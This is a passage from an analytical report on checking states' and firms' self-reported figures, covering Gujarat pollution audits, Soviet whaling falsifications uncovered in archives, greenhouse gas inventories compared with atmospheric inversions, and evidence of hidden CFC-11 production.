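Penalties mattered in Gujarat too. Plants under the new rules cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed because the regulator reserved severe penalties mostly for large violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. Plants with small violations had little to fear from an accurate report, so they kept polluting as before.

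### Checking a party that can refuse

The best-supported finding in these studies is that reports change when the reporter no longer controls the checker or the only record. The effects are large and come from different countries and kinds of report. But the results are hard to apply to states, because in every case somebody had the power to impose the check.

Governments could compel the plants, importers and cities in these studies to cooperate, but a state can refuse an auditor or stay out of an agreement altogether, and no court can make it cooperate. A plant in Gujarat that sends no audit can lose its water and electricity, and in the year before the trial the regulator had cut off utilities at about one plant in ten. Norwegian importers were legally obliged to accept a visit and had to pay for it. The Chinese central government ordered the cities to connect their monitors.

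Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, around three plants in ten filed none in a given year. Some of these plants were exempt or had closed, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, the plants that did not report included especially dirty ones. The new rules made the audits more accurate but made no clear difference to how many plants submitted them.

The plants and cities also had little to lose from a check except the benefits of cheating. An inspector who measures soot in a chimney learns little else of value. The exposure cost (d) was small, so the trials give no estimate of how a state with a military secret would respond to better-paid auditors or more frequent re-checks.

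A second record is also harder to arrange, because a government may be able to order the companies and agencies on its territory to send false figures, a power that a Danish employee doesn't have over a bank reporting to the tax authority. Two reports from the same country may therefore not be independent. China's reform also worked because the central government wanted accurate figures from its cities. If a national government wants to falsify the figures itself, as some have done with their economic statistics, automatic monitors that report only to that government will not stop it.

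States that consent to checks could still use two methods from the Gujarat experiment by paying reviewers from a common fund and having a second team repeat a random sample of the measurements. If a state does not consent, the other parties need their own source of information.

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began tweeting hourly readings of fine particles, and four American consulates later did the same. Their figures were more detailed than the official ones and typically higher, and they led the public to doubt the government's data. Greenstone and colleagues count this among the pressures that led to China's reform. The embassy didn't need access to Chinese monitoring stations because it could measure the polluted air at its own site. This approach would not work for an activity that leaves no trace outside the building where it takes place.

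## Soviet and Japanese whaling records compared with secret archives

Whaling fleets spent months at a time on the open ocean, where usually only their own crews saw what they killed. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), created by a 1946 convention to manage whale stocks, therefore depended on its member states to report their catches. The Soviet Union sent it false reports for about three decades. Soviet crews and scientists also kept accurate records in secret, and enough of these survived for researchers to compare them with the false reports.

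The IWC limited the total catch and set seasons and areas for hunting. It banned killing some species, whales below a minimum length, and mothers with calves. States had to report the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales they caught. Each fleet consisted of small catcher boats and a factory ship that processed the carcasses. Each factory ship had to carry an inspector from its own country.

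Soviet whaling in the Antarctic began in the 1946–47 season with Norwegians on board. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) reports that the illegal catches began in 1948–49, once the Norwegians had left.

### How many whales went unreported

In late October 1966 the factory ship Sovetskaya Ukraina passed through the Suez Canal, officially on its way to the Antarctic. As Clapham and Ivashchenko recount in *A Whale of a Deception* (2009), its fleet turned aside and hunted for more than two weeks in the Arabian Sea and nearby waters. It killed over 300 whales there, mostly humpback and blue whales, which the IWC had protected, and then killed more protected whales in the Antarctic. The Soviet government reported that the fleet killed 2,727 whales that season, all of legal species, when it had actually killed 5,127. Two other Soviet fleets did not report another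 5,323 whales they killed that season.

| Soviet catches, 1946–1986 | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| **Southern Hemisphere, all species** | 185,778 | 338,336 |
| Humpback whales | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whales | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin whales | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| **North Pacific, all species (from 1948)** | 169,615 | 195,783 |
| Sperm whales | 132,505 | 159,286 |
| Sei whales | 11,363 | 7,698 |

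Published totals for the whole campaign differ because the North Pacific records took longer to find. In 2009 Clapham and Ivashchenko put the unreported catch at well over 200,000. In 2011 Ivashchenko and colleagues estimated about 180,000 worldwide, using a provisional figure of at least 30,000 for the North Pacific. They then found more of the fleets' secret reports, and in 2013 *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, by Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, lowered the North Pacific figure to 26,168. Adding the 152,558 from the Southern Hemisphere gives 178,726, the total in Ivashchenko and Clapham (2014), *Too Much Is Never Enough*. That total includes an estimated 5,600 or so sperm whales for years when a fleet's true records are missing.

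This total is the number of whales killed minus the number reported, so invented catches offset some of the unreported ones. The Soviet Union over-reported some species, mainly fin and sei whales, by about 13,000 animals. Excluding these invented catches raises the number of unreported kills to about 192,000.

Where the fleets had nothing to hide, their reports were accurate. In the North Pacific they killed 401 killer whales and reported 401.

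### Why the fleets broke the rules

The Soviet state owned the whaling fleets and set each fleet's production targets. Crews received a 25% bonus for meeting a target and 60% for beating it by 20%. Planners often set the next target at the level the crew had just reached. The Sovetskaya Rossiya produced almost 142,000 tons in 1961–62 against a target of 128,500, so planners raised its target to 138,150 for the following season. They counted the weight of all whales caught, whether or not anyone could use them. Crews sometimes measured a rotten carcass for the record and threw it overboard whole.

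As stocks shrank, legal hunting could no longer meet the targets. Inspectors on the Dalniy Vostok, a North Pacific factory ship, wrote in 1966 that 73% of its catch had broken the rules and the ship had still missed its target.

Yuri Mikhalev, a young biologist on the Sovetskaya Ukraina, complained to the authorities, who stopped his pay for eight months. He kept writing until the fisheries minister, Alexander Ishkov, summoned him to Moscow. By Mikhalev's account, Ishkov offered to end the whaling the next day if Mikhalev could say what would replace its products in the Five-Year Plan. When Mikhalev warned that there would be no whales left for their grandchildren, Ishkov answered that grandchildren could not remove him from his job. Ishkov could lose his job for missing a target in the Plan, and the IWC had no power to punish anyone for a false report.

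### How officials altered the reports

The crew and scientists recorded each whale's species, sex, length and place of capture on a card called a "whale passport". The fleet's inspector and an officer known as the Engineer of Whaling then edited the catch data for foreign readers. They deleted protected species, undersized whales and nursing mothers, or replaced them with legal catches, but left in a few violations to make the data look realistic. The ministry in Moscow probably combined the figures from all the fleets before submitting them, since their total had to stay within the Soviet quota.

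Replacing a whale in the record with another species had an advantage over deleting it, because a fleet that reported too few whales would have had more oil and meat than its catch could explain. According to inspectors on the Dalniy Vostok, a blue whale might be officially recorded as a fin whale, and a right whale as two humpbacks. Similarly, the official in the earlier coal example alters the fuel supply figure to match the false figure for power stations. The need to account for the oil and meat probably explains most of the invented fin and sei whales, although Ivashchenko and Clapham say that the exact reasons for over-reporting are not entirely clear.

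The false data also misled the IWC about which whales needed protection. In 1970 and 1971 the Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed 9,011 female sperm whales and 5,725 males, but reported 1,789 females and 12,290 males. The IWC concluded that whalers were killing too many males. In 1972 it lowered the minimum length for sperm whales to encourage whalers to take more females, which are smaller, but the Soviet fleets had already killed far too many females.

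### Inspectors who shared the bonuses

The national inspectors worked for the ministry that ran the whaling, and they received the same production bonuses as the crews. They also spent months at sea with people whose pay would fall if the inspectors enforced the rules. On one of the fleets commanded by Alexei Solyanik, the most successful Soviet whaling captain, the inspector was his son. The auditors in Gujarat depended on fees from the plants they audited but, unlike the whaling inspectors, did not earn more when the rules were broken.

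The inspectors on the Dalniy Vostok described their main task in 1967 as helping the fleet meet its targets while reducing the number of violations. They acknowledged that the fleet would have missed its yearly target if it had strictly followed the rules.

Some inspectors objected. In 1968 one of them cabled Moscow that the Vladivostok fleet was killing bowhead whales, a protected species, and asked the captain to leave the area. The whaling continued for another two weeks before the ministry ordered the captain to stop. The inspector's report listed 869 illegal catches that season, for which the ministry fined 21 people a total of 1,540 roubles, or about 73 roubles each. The average salary in one of the fleets was 3,600 roubles a year before bonuses.

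### Observers from another whaling nation

Norway proposed putting foreign observers on factory ships in the mid-1950s, but the IWC did not introduce them until 1972. The Soviet Union, often with Japan's help, repeatedly delayed the scheme. It refused to discuss it while other whaling nations were outside the convention, asked for observers from communist countries only, and later demanded a new division of the catch first. In a secret report on the 1961–62 season, Soviet scientists noted that 60% of the whales killed by Soviet fleets in the Antarctic were taken in violation of the rules, and they expected the fleets to stop catching such whales if observers came.

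When the observer scheme finally began, Soviet fleets carried Japanese observers and Japanese fleets carried Soviet ones. The observers on Soviet ships came from the Japanese whaling industry, and Japan was buying Soviet whale meat, so some of them had an interest in ignoring violations. Officers sometimes invited an observer to a cabin for food and vodka while the crew brought illegal whales on board. In 2009 Mikhalev and two co-authors revealed that the Sovetskaya Ukraina had continued to falsify its minke whale catches. Its crew might kill three whales and report two larger ones. They thought other Soviet fleets had probably done the same.

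The observers nevertheless seem to have reduced underreporting. In 1966 the Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed 15,205 sperm whales and reported 9,477. For 1974 to 1977, the official sperm whale figures differ from the fleets' secret scientific reports by only nine animals in total. The fleets had depleted the stocks by then, so catches were much smaller and there was less to hide. But the large unreported catches ended at about the time the observers arrived, even though they came from a country with its own reasons to overlook violations.

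### What other governments suspected

Other countries had many clues before 1972 that the Soviet Union was underreporting its catch. It was adding factory ships to its Antarctic fleet even though whale stocks were shrinking and its quota was only a fifth of the total catch. Some governments may have assumed that a planned economy could afford to run whaling at a loss.

In the two seasons from 1959 to 1961, two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks south of Australia and New Zealand. Whaling stations on the coasts of both countries had to close for lack of whales. Their operators could see the harm but could not prove who had caused it, which is one of the difficulties Dai identified in relying on victims to monitor a treaty.

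In 1965, the Australian biologist Graeme Chittleborough came close to proving that the Soviet Union was misreporting its catches. He calculated that humpbacks were dying much faster than the reported catches could explain. He also noticed a discrepancy in two numbered metal tags, which scientists had fired into whales to track their movements. The Soviet Union had returned the tags and reported that they came from a sperm whale and a fin whale, but the International Whaling Commission's (IWC) records showed that both had been fired into humpbacks. Chittleborough published this without naming the country, and the IWC did not follow it up.

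A committee of three scientists that assessed whale stocks for the IWC in the early 1960s found the Soviet data so odd that it ignored most of them. One member, Sidney Holt, recalled Solyanik telling him that the committee "should not waste too much time" trying to understand the data. Norwegian whaling companies and officials discussed Soviet cheating among themselves in 1960, but Norway did not accuse the Soviet Union at the IWC for fear that the Soviets would leave. The convention also gave states no procedure for reporting other states' violations.

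Detection was therefore less of a problem than the response to it. In the earlier model's terms, p was well above zero, but s was close to zero because nobody was willing to act on the evidence. But few outsiders guessed how large the illegal catch was, and a better estimate might have made silence harder to justify.

### How the true figures survived

The disclosure began by chance in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Peter Best, a South African biologist, complained that he had data on too few right whale foetuses to publish a study of pregnancy in the species. Robert Brownell, an American colleague, mentioned this to the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov, who offered data on several hundred. Countries had agreed in 1935 to protect right whales, so nobody should have had data on that many.

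In late 1993 Yablokov, by then an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, told a conference of marine mammal scientists in Texas that the Soviet Union had conducted a vast campaign of illegal whaling. Several former Soviet whale biologists then helped to correct the record. One of them, Dmitry Tormosov, had secretly kept more than 57,000 whale passports covering 15 years of one fleet's catches. The rules required scientists to destroy the passports, usually by burning, within a few months of each voyage, but Tormosov thought this was an unacceptable waste of data.

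These biologists preserved the evidence but did not expose the fraud while it was happening. Alfred Berzin, who headed the marine mammal laboratory in Vladivostok, criticised the whaling in reports that the state kept secret. He also worked as a whaling expert for the regional censors. In his memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (Berzin 2008), he writes that he never thought of publishing what he had promised to keep secret. The memoir's editors add that, after the Soviet collapse, some of those who had promoted the illegal whaling destroyed many of the true records.

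Ivashchenko later found more of the fleets' secret reports in Russian public archives, and she and her colleagues interviewed former whalers and scientists. Even the secret documents sometimes contradicted each other. For 1967, the Dalniy Vostok's production report lists 4,785 whales and no right or gray whales, while the reports by its scientists and inspectors list 5,097, including 132 right and 124 gray whales. Ivashchenko and colleagues could not explain why officials had falsified a document that no foreigner would see. They used the scientists' and inspectors' reports where they could, partly because people who had worked with the fleets vouched for them.

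### What Soviet data revealed about Japan

The true Soviet records also let researchers test other countries' reports. Female sperm whales rarely reach 11.6 metres, the minimum length for factory fleets before 1972. *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) compares Soviet and Japanese catches in the North Pacific in 1968 and 1969. Soviet fleets killed 12,578 females, of which 6.6% were long enough, while Japanese fleets reported killing 1,568 females and listed 97.3% of them as long enough.

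After adjusting for hunting effort, Ivashchenko and Clapham found that Japan had reported up to 9.1 times as many legal-sized females as the Soviet fleets caught. This is stronger evidence of fraud than the gap in percentages, which could also have arisen if Japanese crews obeyed the rules and spared small females while Soviet crews killed every whale they found. Sparing small whales would not have given Japan more large ones. Better hunting grounds do not seem to explain the difference either. *Study suggests Japan falsified whale hunting data during the 1960s* (Reed, 2015) describes one comparison from August 1969, in which Japan reported 30 times as many legal-sized females as a Soviet fleet in the same area at the same time. Soviet crews had no reason to pass up large females, since their bonuses depended on weight.

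The pattern was similar in the Southern Hemisphere. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compared Japanese reports with the records of the Soviet fleet whose passports Tormosov had saved. Before observers arrived in 1972, only 2.8% of the females that the Soviet fleet killed were of legal size, whereas Japan reported that 98.5% of its females were. Japan also reported that 88.5% of its females were between 11.6 and 12 metres long, just above the legal minimum. Auditors' readings in Gujarat clustered just below the pollution limit in much the same way.

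The IWC's scientists had complained about such clustering in 1964, but they had no accurate measurements to compare with the reports. The Soviet data make it very likely that Japanese fleets killed many undersized females and exaggerated their lengths. The data cannot show how many whales Japan left out of its reports, or whether the government knew. More direct evidence exists for some Japanese coastal stations, including papers by a former station manager on falsified catches.

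### Cases that never come to light

Archives can settle questions that inspectors and outside scientists could only argue about, but the answers come very late. Yablokov disclosed the illegal whaling 45 years after it began, and the revised North Pacific catch totals came 20 years after that. By then the information was useful to historians and to biologists studying how whale populations recover, but it could no longer help the IWC set catch limits or stop the fleets.

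The evidence also depended on unusual luck. The Soviet state collapsed, Tormosov had disobeyed an order to destroy his records, and Yablokov had both the knowledge and the position to speak. Outsiders also learned much of what they know about the Soviet biological weapons programme from insiders and after political change. A government that stays in power and destroys its files may never appear on a list of proven cases, so such a list understates how common concealment is and probably overrepresents fallen regimes.

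The whaling case cannot show how often states misreport, because honest reporting rarely attracts this kind of investigation. Also, not every secret activity leaves as many records as Soviet whaling did. Planners needed production figures and biologists needed measurements, so hundreds of people helped to create accurate records of the catches that officials were hiding. A smaller project, with fewer staff and no need to report its output to other offices, could leave much less for an archivist to find.

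## Greenhouse gas inventories checked against the atmosphere

Researchers can check greenhouse gas inventories against measurements of the atmosphere, whereas they had to wait for an archive to open to check Soviet whaling reports. Methane that leaks from a pipeline, for example, drifts across borders, and satellites and foreign monitoring stations can measure it. An atmospheric inversion uses such measurements and wind patterns to estimate the original emissions. Scientists have compared inversions with the inventories of most countries and found many large gaps, but few are good evidence of concealment.

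### How an inversion works

Sun, Zhang and colleagues estimated Europe's methane emissions from 2019 to 2023 in *Assessment of methane emissions from European countries using satellite and surface observations*. They started from a prior, a first estimate of how much methane comes from where. They used EDGAR, a global emissions database, for human activity and added estimates for wetlands and other natural sources. They divided the region into 824 areas and assumed that the prior for each could be wrong by about 50%.

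They then fed the prior into a transport model, a computer simulation of how winds carry a gas and how chemical reactions remove it. The model calculated the methane concentration to expect at each place and time if the prior were right. By changing the emissions of one area at a time and rerunning the model, they worked out how much each area affected each measurement. They also had to correct for methane that blew in from outside Europe.

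The observations were about 7.5 million satellite readings a year and daily averages from 31 ground stations. Where the measured concentrations were higher than the simulated ones, emissions upwind were probably higher than the prior. The last step finds the emissions that best fit both the observations and the prior, with more weight on whichever is less uncertain. For a single source, the calculation reduces to

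corrected estimate = prior + w × (observed estimate − prior)

w = a² / (a² + b²)

The observed estimate is the figure the measurements alone would imply. The uncertainty of the prior is a, and the uncertainty of the observed estimate, including errors in the simulated winds, is b. Suppose a country's prior is 10 million tonnes of methane, give or take 5, and the observed estimate is 15, give or take 2.5. Then w is 0.8 and the corrected estimate is 14, give or take about 2.2. If measurements are scarce and b is 10, w falls to 0.2 and the corrected estimate is 11, give or take about 4.5.

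The result for a poorly observed country therefore stays close to the prior, whatever the country emits. If the prior is the country's own report, a government that left out a third of its emissions could look almost honest. Even in Europe, the measurements Sun and colleagues used provided only about 100 independent pieces of information for 824 areas, mostly from ground stations in and around Germany. Many tropical countries have few or no stations, and clouds often block the satellites' view.

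The formula also treats errors as random. Deng, Ciais and colleagues (2025), in *Global greenhouse gas reconciliation 2022*, warn that the errors are mainly systematic and come from the choice of transport model and other settings, so taking more measurements does not average them out. Researchers therefore run several inversions and report the spread of results. A constant bias affects trends less than totals, so inversions track changes in a country's emissions from year to year better than they estimate the total. Neighbouring sources, such as the wetlands and gas fields of Russia's Yamal Peninsula, are also hard to separate. Industrial gases such as CFC-11 and HFC-23 are easier to trace because they have no natural sources.

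### What the comparisons found

Deng and colleagues compared inventories with 22 global inversions covering carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide. They could not check carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, because the inversions treat those emissions as known, subtract them, and attribute the rest to forests and soils. The subtracted figures come partly from developed countries' own reports. If the officials in the earlier coal example understated their power-station emissions, the missing carbon dioxide would appear, if anywhere, as weaker absorption by the country's forests.

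Atmospheric inversions can check countries' reports of the carbon that land absorbs or releases. Worldwide, countries reported that managed land absorbed 0.53 billion tonnes of carbon a year from 2001 to 2020, close to the 0.51 billion estimated by ground-based inversions. The differences are far larger for individual countries. Russia and Canada reported much less absorption than the inversions estimated, which made their own records look worse. Brazil reported that its managed land released a steady 47 million tonnes of carbon a year from 2011 to 2016, while estimates from ground-based inversions rose from about 100 million to 600 million.

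*Worldwide inference of national methane emissions by inversion of satellite observations* (2025), a Salata Institute research brief, describes the most direct test for methane. James East and colleagues at Harvard University used countries' latest reports to the UNFCCC as the prior, so each result is a correction to what a government reported.

| Million tonnes a year | Reported | Atmospheric estimate | Source |
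|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, carbon absorbed by managed land, 2011–2020 | 180 | 450–480 | Deng and colleagues |
| Canada, carbon absorbed by managed land, 2001–2021 | close to 0 | 130 | Deng and colleagues |
| Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan, methane from fossil fuels, 2010s | 1.5 | 3 | Deng and colleagues |
| United States, methane from oil and gas, 2023 | 8.5 | 13.2 | Salata Institute |
| China, methane from coal, 2023 | 21.2 | 14.0 | Salata Institute |
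| World, all methane from human activity, 2023 | 326 | 375 | Salata Institute |

Errors in national emissions reports are large in both directions, so they look more like poor data than a common strategy. If governments were mainly hiding emissions, most errors should be underestimates. The Harvard inversion estimated emissions more than 50% above the reported figures for 44 of 161 countries, but at least 23% below them for another quarter. Bangladesh reported a seventh of the methane that the inversion attributed to its rice fields, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported about three times the inversion's estimate for waste. Overreporting can also be useful to a state, since a high baseline lets it later report a reduction without cutting anything.

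A further check came from MethaneSAT, a satellite owned by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. Its first assessment, in February 2026, put methane from oil and gas 50% above the figures in EDGAR and in the inventory of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In California's San Joaquin basin, it found twice as much methane from all sources as the EPA had estimated for 2020. Williams, Benmergui and colleagues (2026), in *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins*, found that both inventories were also consistently too low for individual counties and districts. Outside the United States, the comparison is with EDGAR, a research database, and not with what governments reported. The monitoring was also fragile, as operators lost contact with the $88 million satellite after a year, according to Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First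 Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*.

### Which gaps exceed the error of the method

The reported global methane total of 326 million tonnes falls within the range of the Harvard inversions, 299 million to 392 million tonnes, so the gap between the reported total and the best estimate could be due to uncertainty in the inversions. About 50 million tonnes of the best estimate come from hydroelectric reservoirs and minor sources that national reports do not consistently include.

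Nitrous oxide inventories are even harder to check. Inventories and inversions roughly agree for China and the United States, while the European Union's reported emissions are about 20% below the inversion estimates. The gaps are wider in many tropical countries, but measurements there are so sparse that the results depend heavily on the prior emissions estimate. Deng and colleagues conclude that inversions cannot "falsify" most national reports of nitrous oxide.

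Russia's methane figures are also hard to judge. Replacing EDGAR with another database as the prior raised the satellite-based estimate for Russia by 45% and the ground-based one by 75%. For Venezuela, even the direction of the error is uncertain. In 2010 its reported methane from fossil fuels was about four times the inversion estimate, but the Harvard inversion for 2023 raised its oil and gas figure by 2.9 million tonnes.

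The gaps for India and Pakistan are more convincing, because satellite and ground-based inversions both gave estimates more than 50% above the reports. The two methods also agree on Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan. Sun and colleagues found emissions 27–62% above the national reports in the Netherlands, Germany and Italy, whose inventories have a good reputation. Aircraft readings not used in the inversion supported the higher estimate for Germany. MethaneSAT and the Harvard inversion, which used different instruments, both gave higher estimates of methane from American oil and gas than the official inventory.

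The largest gap is in the Persian Gulf, where the inversions of Deng and colleagues estimated methane emissions from fossil fuels at eight or nine times the reported level in the 2010s. Errors in the modelled winds are far too small to explain this gap, but it does not prove that Gulf governments concealed the difference. Iraq's only report dated from 1997 and Oman's from 1994, so the researchers had to extend old figures to cover later years. The region also has few ground stations, and the inversions took their starting estimates from EDGAR, not the national reports. The Gulf states also differ from one another. In the Harvard inversion, Qatar was one of only five major gas producers that met an industry target for low leakage.

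Newer reports should allow a fairer comparison. *National greenhouse gas budgets reconciliation 2025* (Deng, Ciais and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to 2024 with 30 inversions. It also uses the first biennial transparency reports, which give annual figures for most developing countries for the first time.

### Different totals without a false figure

Large gaps can also arise when everyone's numbers are accurate. Lamb, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Differences in anthropogenic greenhouse gas emissions estimates explained*, calculated the world's average annual emissions from 2014 to 2023 under three conventions:

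- Under the rules for national inventories, the total was 44.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.
- Under the rules of the models that researchers use to set climate benchmarks, it was 54.5 billion.
- When the aim was to explain changes in the atmosphere, it was 56.4 billion.

Most of the difference between the first two comes from forests. Inventories attribute to human activity all the carbon that "managed" land absorbs or releases. The models count only the direct effects of actions such as felling and replanting, and leave out the extra growth caused by increased carbon dioxide in the air. This difference in method accounts for 8.9 billion tonnes a year. The rest comes mainly from international aviation and shipping, which national totals exclude, and from lower methane figures in national reports. The third convention adds gases that the Montreal Protocol already regulates,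 along with methane and nitrous oxide from all fires, and subtracts the carbon dioxide that cement absorbs.

Suppose a state emits 200 million tonnes from fuel and industry, and its forests absorb 60 million. Replanting accounts for 10 million of that, and faster growth in air richer in carbon dioxide accounts for the other 50 million. The state's inventory subtracts all 60 million and shows net emissions of 140 million tonnes, while a modeller would subtract only the 10 million from replanting and get 190 million, without either figure being false.

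Supporters of the inventory rule defend it on practical grounds, since a forester can measure how much carbon a forest gained but not how much of the gain was due to replanting and how much to the changing air. Critics object that the rule credits governments with absorption they did nothing to cause. Lamb and colleagues point out that reaching net zero carbon dioxide worldwide by the inventory definition would not, on its own, stop global warming.

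States also decide which land counts as managed. The definition covers land with production, ecological or social functions, which can include national parks and areas where the authorities fight fires. Most developed countries classify all their forest as managed, while Brazil's inventory leaves out nearly half of its forest. Many governments do not publish a usable map of their managed land, so outsiders have to guess where its boundaries lie. When Deng and colleagues used maps closer to the official definitions, the gaps for Russia and Canada narrowed and Brazil's grew. They recommend that every country publish a map of its managed land.

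Countries face a similar choice over whether to count emissions from wildfires. Australia and Canada exclude them from their totals as natural disturbances, and no other country has yet done so. Portugal, for example, counted the severe fires of 2017. A country that excludes these emissions must also exclude the carbon that burnt areas absorb as they grow back, so the option is less convenient than it looks for countries with large fires. This rule may be one reason why Canada reported so little absorption.

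### Who gains from a lenient method

Countries with large forests gain from a broad definition of managed land. Oil and gas producers gain when inventories omit "ultra-emitters", brief leaks of more than 20 tonnes of methane an hour. Most countries leave these out because they occur at random and are difficult to quantify. Countries with many cattle gain from old emission factors. India used a basic method from the 2006 guidelines for its livestock, and methods from the 2019 update would raise its figure for 2010 by 48–60%. That would close much of the gap between India's reported methane and atmospheric estimates, but UNFCCC rules prescribe the 2006 guidelines even for developed countries.

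Rich countries also leave sources out of their wastewater inventories. In *Inconsistent national reports undercount wastewater emissions*, Song, Ponder and colleagues (2026) checked which of five sources, such as latrines, septic tanks and treatment plants, each of 38 countries had included. They then recalculated the totals using recent field measurements rather than an inversion. Emissions were 19–27% higher than reported. Including every source would raise Spain's reported methane from wastewater by about 450% and Finland's nitrous oxide by about 550%. Both governments have statisticians, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain the omissions. Concealment also seems unlikely, because septic tanks are not secret and anyone who read the reports closely could see what was missing.

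It is hard to call any of this concealment. A ministry that uses a permitted emission factor and names it in its report has hidden nothing, even if it chose the factor because it was low. Proving concealment would require evidence of what officials knew, such as the second set of records that Soviet whalers kept. An inversion can't provide that, because it only estimates emissions. A government that keeps an old factor for years after several studies have pointed to the same error has less of an excuse, but it may still be within the rules.

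Anyone who can influence the reporting rules has even less need to falsify a report. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes how the American oil and gas industry tried to weaken methane reporting while preserving the federal reporting system it relied on. If such an effort succeeds, companies can report low figures without breaking the rules, and their government can add them up in good faith.

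### Governments that check themselves

Switzerland, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Australia already compare their inventories with inversions. The United Kingdom was among the first to do so, and unlike most countries, it also publishes a detailed map of its emissions. Such a map gives an inversion a better prior and makes it easier to tell which sector a discrepancy comes from.

The guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change encourage these comparisons as a consistency check but do not require them. The official figure still comes from activity data and emission factors. A discrepancy gives the compilers a reason to re-examine a particular sector or region, though they may find that the atmospheric estimate is wrong. The European Union's 2024 methane regulation takes a more direct approach to fossil fuels by requiring companies to measure emissions at the source and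 look for leaks regularly, which should replace some of the generic factors with measurements.

The governments that volunteer for atmospheric checks probably have little to hide, so we can learn little from them about how a dishonest government would respond. But a government cannot prevent others from checking its emissions. East and colleagues examined methane emissions from 161 countries without needing their permission, and have put the results online.

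### When a large emitter stops reporting

The United States, the world's second-largest emitter, no longer publishes an inventory. As a member of the UNFCCC, it must submit one by 15 April each year. In 2025 it missed the deadline for the first time in nearly 30 years, according to CBS News' *The EPA didn't release its annual U.S. greenhouse gas emissions report*. The EPA had finished that inventory, but the public saw it only after a records request (Lyon 2026, *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas*). The agency released no inventory in 2026 and apparently had not begun work on that year's edition. The last official inventory, from 2024, covers emissions through 2022, according to the consultancy ALL4.

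The United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The country must still report under the parent treaty, the UNFCCC, until its withdrawal from that treaty takes effect on 27 February 2027, the date given in the United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2026). As of December 2026, the United States is still a member and has failed to meet its reporting obligation two years in a row.

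Outsiders have supplied much of the missing data. On 15 April 2026, the old deadline, the University of Maryland published its own inventory, as Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA stopped tracking emissions. So this university stepped in*. The university used the EPA's methods and estimated gross emissions for 2024 at 6,205 million tonnes, according to the trade publication Waste Dive, almost the same as the year before. In October, Hersher (2026) reported in *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* that the United States was the only major economy whose emissions rose dramatically in 2025.

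This worked because the EPA's methods were public and the university could still get the data it needed. If the government also stopped publishing energy statistics, outsiders would have much less to work with. The substitute also has no official standing. *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States* (Desai, Camobreco and colleagues, 2026) states that it is neither a national inventory nor a submission to the UNFCCC. Expert reviewers therefore have no US government report to examine, and no US official has to defend the figures.

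The loss is large. Lamb and colleagues estimate that complete and timely inventories covered only about a third of the world's emissions, nearly all from developed countries, and the United States accounted for at least a third of that share. American states had also relied on the federal data. Maine had to delay its latest emissions report while it and other states worked with the University of Maryland to replace the missing figures, according to the Bangor Daily News (2026). Future inversions that start from national reports will have to use an outdated American figure or an unofficial one. Other governments may be less willing to answer detailed questions about their own inventories while the second-largest emitter submits nothing.

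## Hidden production of banned industrial gases

CFC-11 is a much clearer example of concealment than methane. Manufacturers used this gas to make insulating foam until scientists found that it damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect that layer, governments agreed to end production worldwide by 2010, and from 2006 they reported almost no production. In 2018 scientists found strong evidence that somebody was still making it.

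### A decline that slowed

CFC-11 keeps leaking from old foam long after production ends. In 2008, foam and other products still held about 1.4 million tonnes of it. As this store empties, the leaks should shrink and the concentration in the air should fall faster. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decline at remote measurement sites instead slowed, from 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012 to 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

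Scientists can estimate worldwide emissions from such figures with a simple budget:

emissions = amount destroyed in a year + change in the amount in the air

In 2016 the atmosphere contained roughly 5.3 million tonnes of CFC-11, or about 230 parts per trillion. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys about one part in 57.5 each year, or 92,000 tonnes. The total fell by only 23,000 tonnes a year, so emissions must have been about 69,000 tonnes a year. Montzka and colleagues' fuller calculation put emissions at 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, compared with 54,000 for 2002 to 2012, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year.

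The weakest part of the estimate is the amount of CFC-11 destroyed. A 7% slowdown in destruction would account for half of the apparent increase in emissions. The winds that carry CFC-11 up to where sunlight destroys it changed in those years, and Montzka and colleagues concluded that the true increase might be as little as half their estimate.

Two other observations made it hard to attribute the whole change to winds. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50%, and in computer simulations it grew only when northern emissions rose. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 also began to rise and fall together with other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts, which it had not done before 2013.

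Old foam was an unlikely source of the unexplained CFC-11. Demolishing buildings should release the gas first in the rich countries that used most of it in the 1970s, but American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Some chemical plants may also make CFC-11 by accident, though probably not much. Montzka and colleagues therefore inferred new, unreported production. Forecasters had expected CFC-11's decline to speed up after 2002, and its failure to do so was an earlier clue that nobody could explain for a decade.

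### Tracing the gas to eastern China

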